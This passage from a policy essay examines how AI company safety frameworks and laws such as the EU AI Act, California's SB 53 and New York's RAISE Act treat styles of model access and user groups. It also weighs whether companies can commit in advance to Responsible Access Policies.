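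OpenAI also writes that protections must be sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". Here, "access" seems to mean what the model can reach, such as the internet or an employee's files, rather than who can reach the model. Both kinds of access matter for agents, and a framework that uses one word for them could easily leave one out.

OpenAI introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to apply parts of its existing approach to specific regulations. The framework sorts risks into cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its chapters cover tasks such as security, reporting and expert advice, but none is devoted to user groups or types of access.

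Like OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework did not address how a model's risk category might vary with the style of access. In a September 2025 version, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from outside launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This adds a user group but still does not distinguish between styles of access.

Meta once offered hardly any procedure for deciding whether to release a model. Kembery and Reed could cite only a remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta would not open-source a model if there was "some qualitative change" in its abilities and open-sourcing it seemed irresponsible. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta stops developing a model at the highest risk level. At the next level down, it does not release the model and lets only a core research team use it.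 Below that, it may release the model. The framework therefore treats release largely as a single decision, the approach the matrix was meant to replace.

Companies also disagree about who may set standards for open weights. Kembery and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it lacks "the legitimacy to make claims here" because it mainly develops proprietary systems. Its reluctance is understandable, but it leaves companies that already release open weights to set the rules for the only access style that can't be reversed.

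### What the EU's AI Act distinguishes

Kembery and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no major law explicitly distinguished between styles of access or specified which style companies should give to whom. They based this partly on three articles of the European Union's AI Act.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. The main criterion is capability, which the Act presumes is high enough if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission may also consider a model's reach, for instance whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Kembery and colleagues point out that the article does not indicate how the kind of access affects the risk. A model starts with the same classification whether people can download it or only query it. Research on removing safeguards gives good reason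 to treat these cases differently, but lawmakers have not used that evidence.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and to publish a summary of the training data. Kembery and colleagues found it unclear how detailed this summary should be. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template that partly settles this.

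The same article exempts free and open-source models with public weights from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The 2024 finding was too broad even at the time, because the Act did treat at least one access style differently. But the exemption reduces a provider's paperwork on the grounds that openness already informs people, and it gives no guidance on whether publishing the weights is wise.

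Article 92 lets the Commission test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act names these types of access but doesn't specify when an evaluator should get each one. Kembery and colleagues' criticism of this article still holds. The research needed to supply the missing detail now exists, and guidance could draw on the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues matched to the Code of Practice.

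Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for refusing access under Article 92. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No company framework gives an outsider this power to roll back a hosted model, though an order can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

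Unclear rules can affect who gets access. In 2024, Meta decided not to open-source a model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. European researchers lost that option, though no one had judged that they would misuse the model.

### What American states require

California's 2025 frontier-model law, SB 53, relies heavily on frameworks for catastrophic risks that large developers must write, publish and follow. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This definition covers chat, fine-tuning and downloads, and the same basic duties apply to each.

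California's law treats staff and evaluators differently from other users, but it does not distinguish between types of customer. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. This helps explain why company policies and laws have the same gap. If companies never wrote procedures for deciding who gets which access, lawmakers who borrowed from their documents had none to copy. Kembery and colleagues wanted governments to consider requiring best practice in access decisions, but a law can't usefully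 do that until someone has written down what best practice is.

The laws have also led companies to split their commitments between documents. Anthropic handles legal definitions in separate compliance frameworks, much as OpenAI does. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a law that singles out internal use has had little effect on Anthropic's obligations in that area. To learn the access rules, a customer may now have to read a safety policy, a compliance document and the terms of a verification programme.

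Federal law could replace some of the state rules. Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He says that it would override significant parts of state law, and that its federal rules seem to make it very hard for the government to block a deployment. Mowshowitz doesn't consider the bill clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, under these principles, companies would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block internal use as well as commercial release. This would let the government intervene much earlier than the voluntary arrangements in the June executive order do. The principles Mathur lists concern whether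 a model advances to the next stage, and she mentions none on which customers should get fine-tuning or reduced safeguards.

The 2024 finding still holds in a narrower form. Laws now distinguish open weights from other models, evaluators from customers, and internal from external use, but none of the EU, California or New York laws contains a procedure for matching access styles to user groups.

### Can companies commit themselves in advance?

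The main objection to Responsible Access Policies is that models change too quickly for detailed promises. Anthropic's experience supports this objection. The company has published nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each change. It had also required a full assessment every three months, and found that such frequent testing took effort away from improving the tests. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic now calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

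Threats also change. In October 2024, Anthropic removed distillation from the attacks its lower security standard had to withstand, because the models under that standard did not yet have dangerous abilities. By early 2026, it had accused three companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. The decision may have been right for those models, but a list of threats written in 2024 would have needed revision within two years.

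Kembery and Reed answer that a company can revise its commitments openly, and that it should promise to review them regularly. Anthropic already does much of this. It records what changed in each version of its policy, keeps the current text online and commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed the main procedures.

A company can be open about its safety promises and still weaken them when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about the limits on what it would do alone than to retain commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies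 would weaken theirs. Anthropic can also publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. A company could reduce this problem by announcing any loosening of its safety rules several weeks ahead, while still tightening them immediately.

The objection is also much stronger for tests and technical controls, which depend on the next model's unknown capabilities, than for rules about people, which depend on them far less. A company can decide now who may apply for special access, what they must show, how long a decision should take, who hears appeals and how much notice customers get before a withdrawal. Anthropic has already set eligibility rules and target decision times for its cyber programme.

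The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how useful such rules could be. A plan to verify users' nationality, keep essential services running and move everyone else to an older model would not have required forecasting what Mythos 5 could do, and Anthropic could have reused it for later models.
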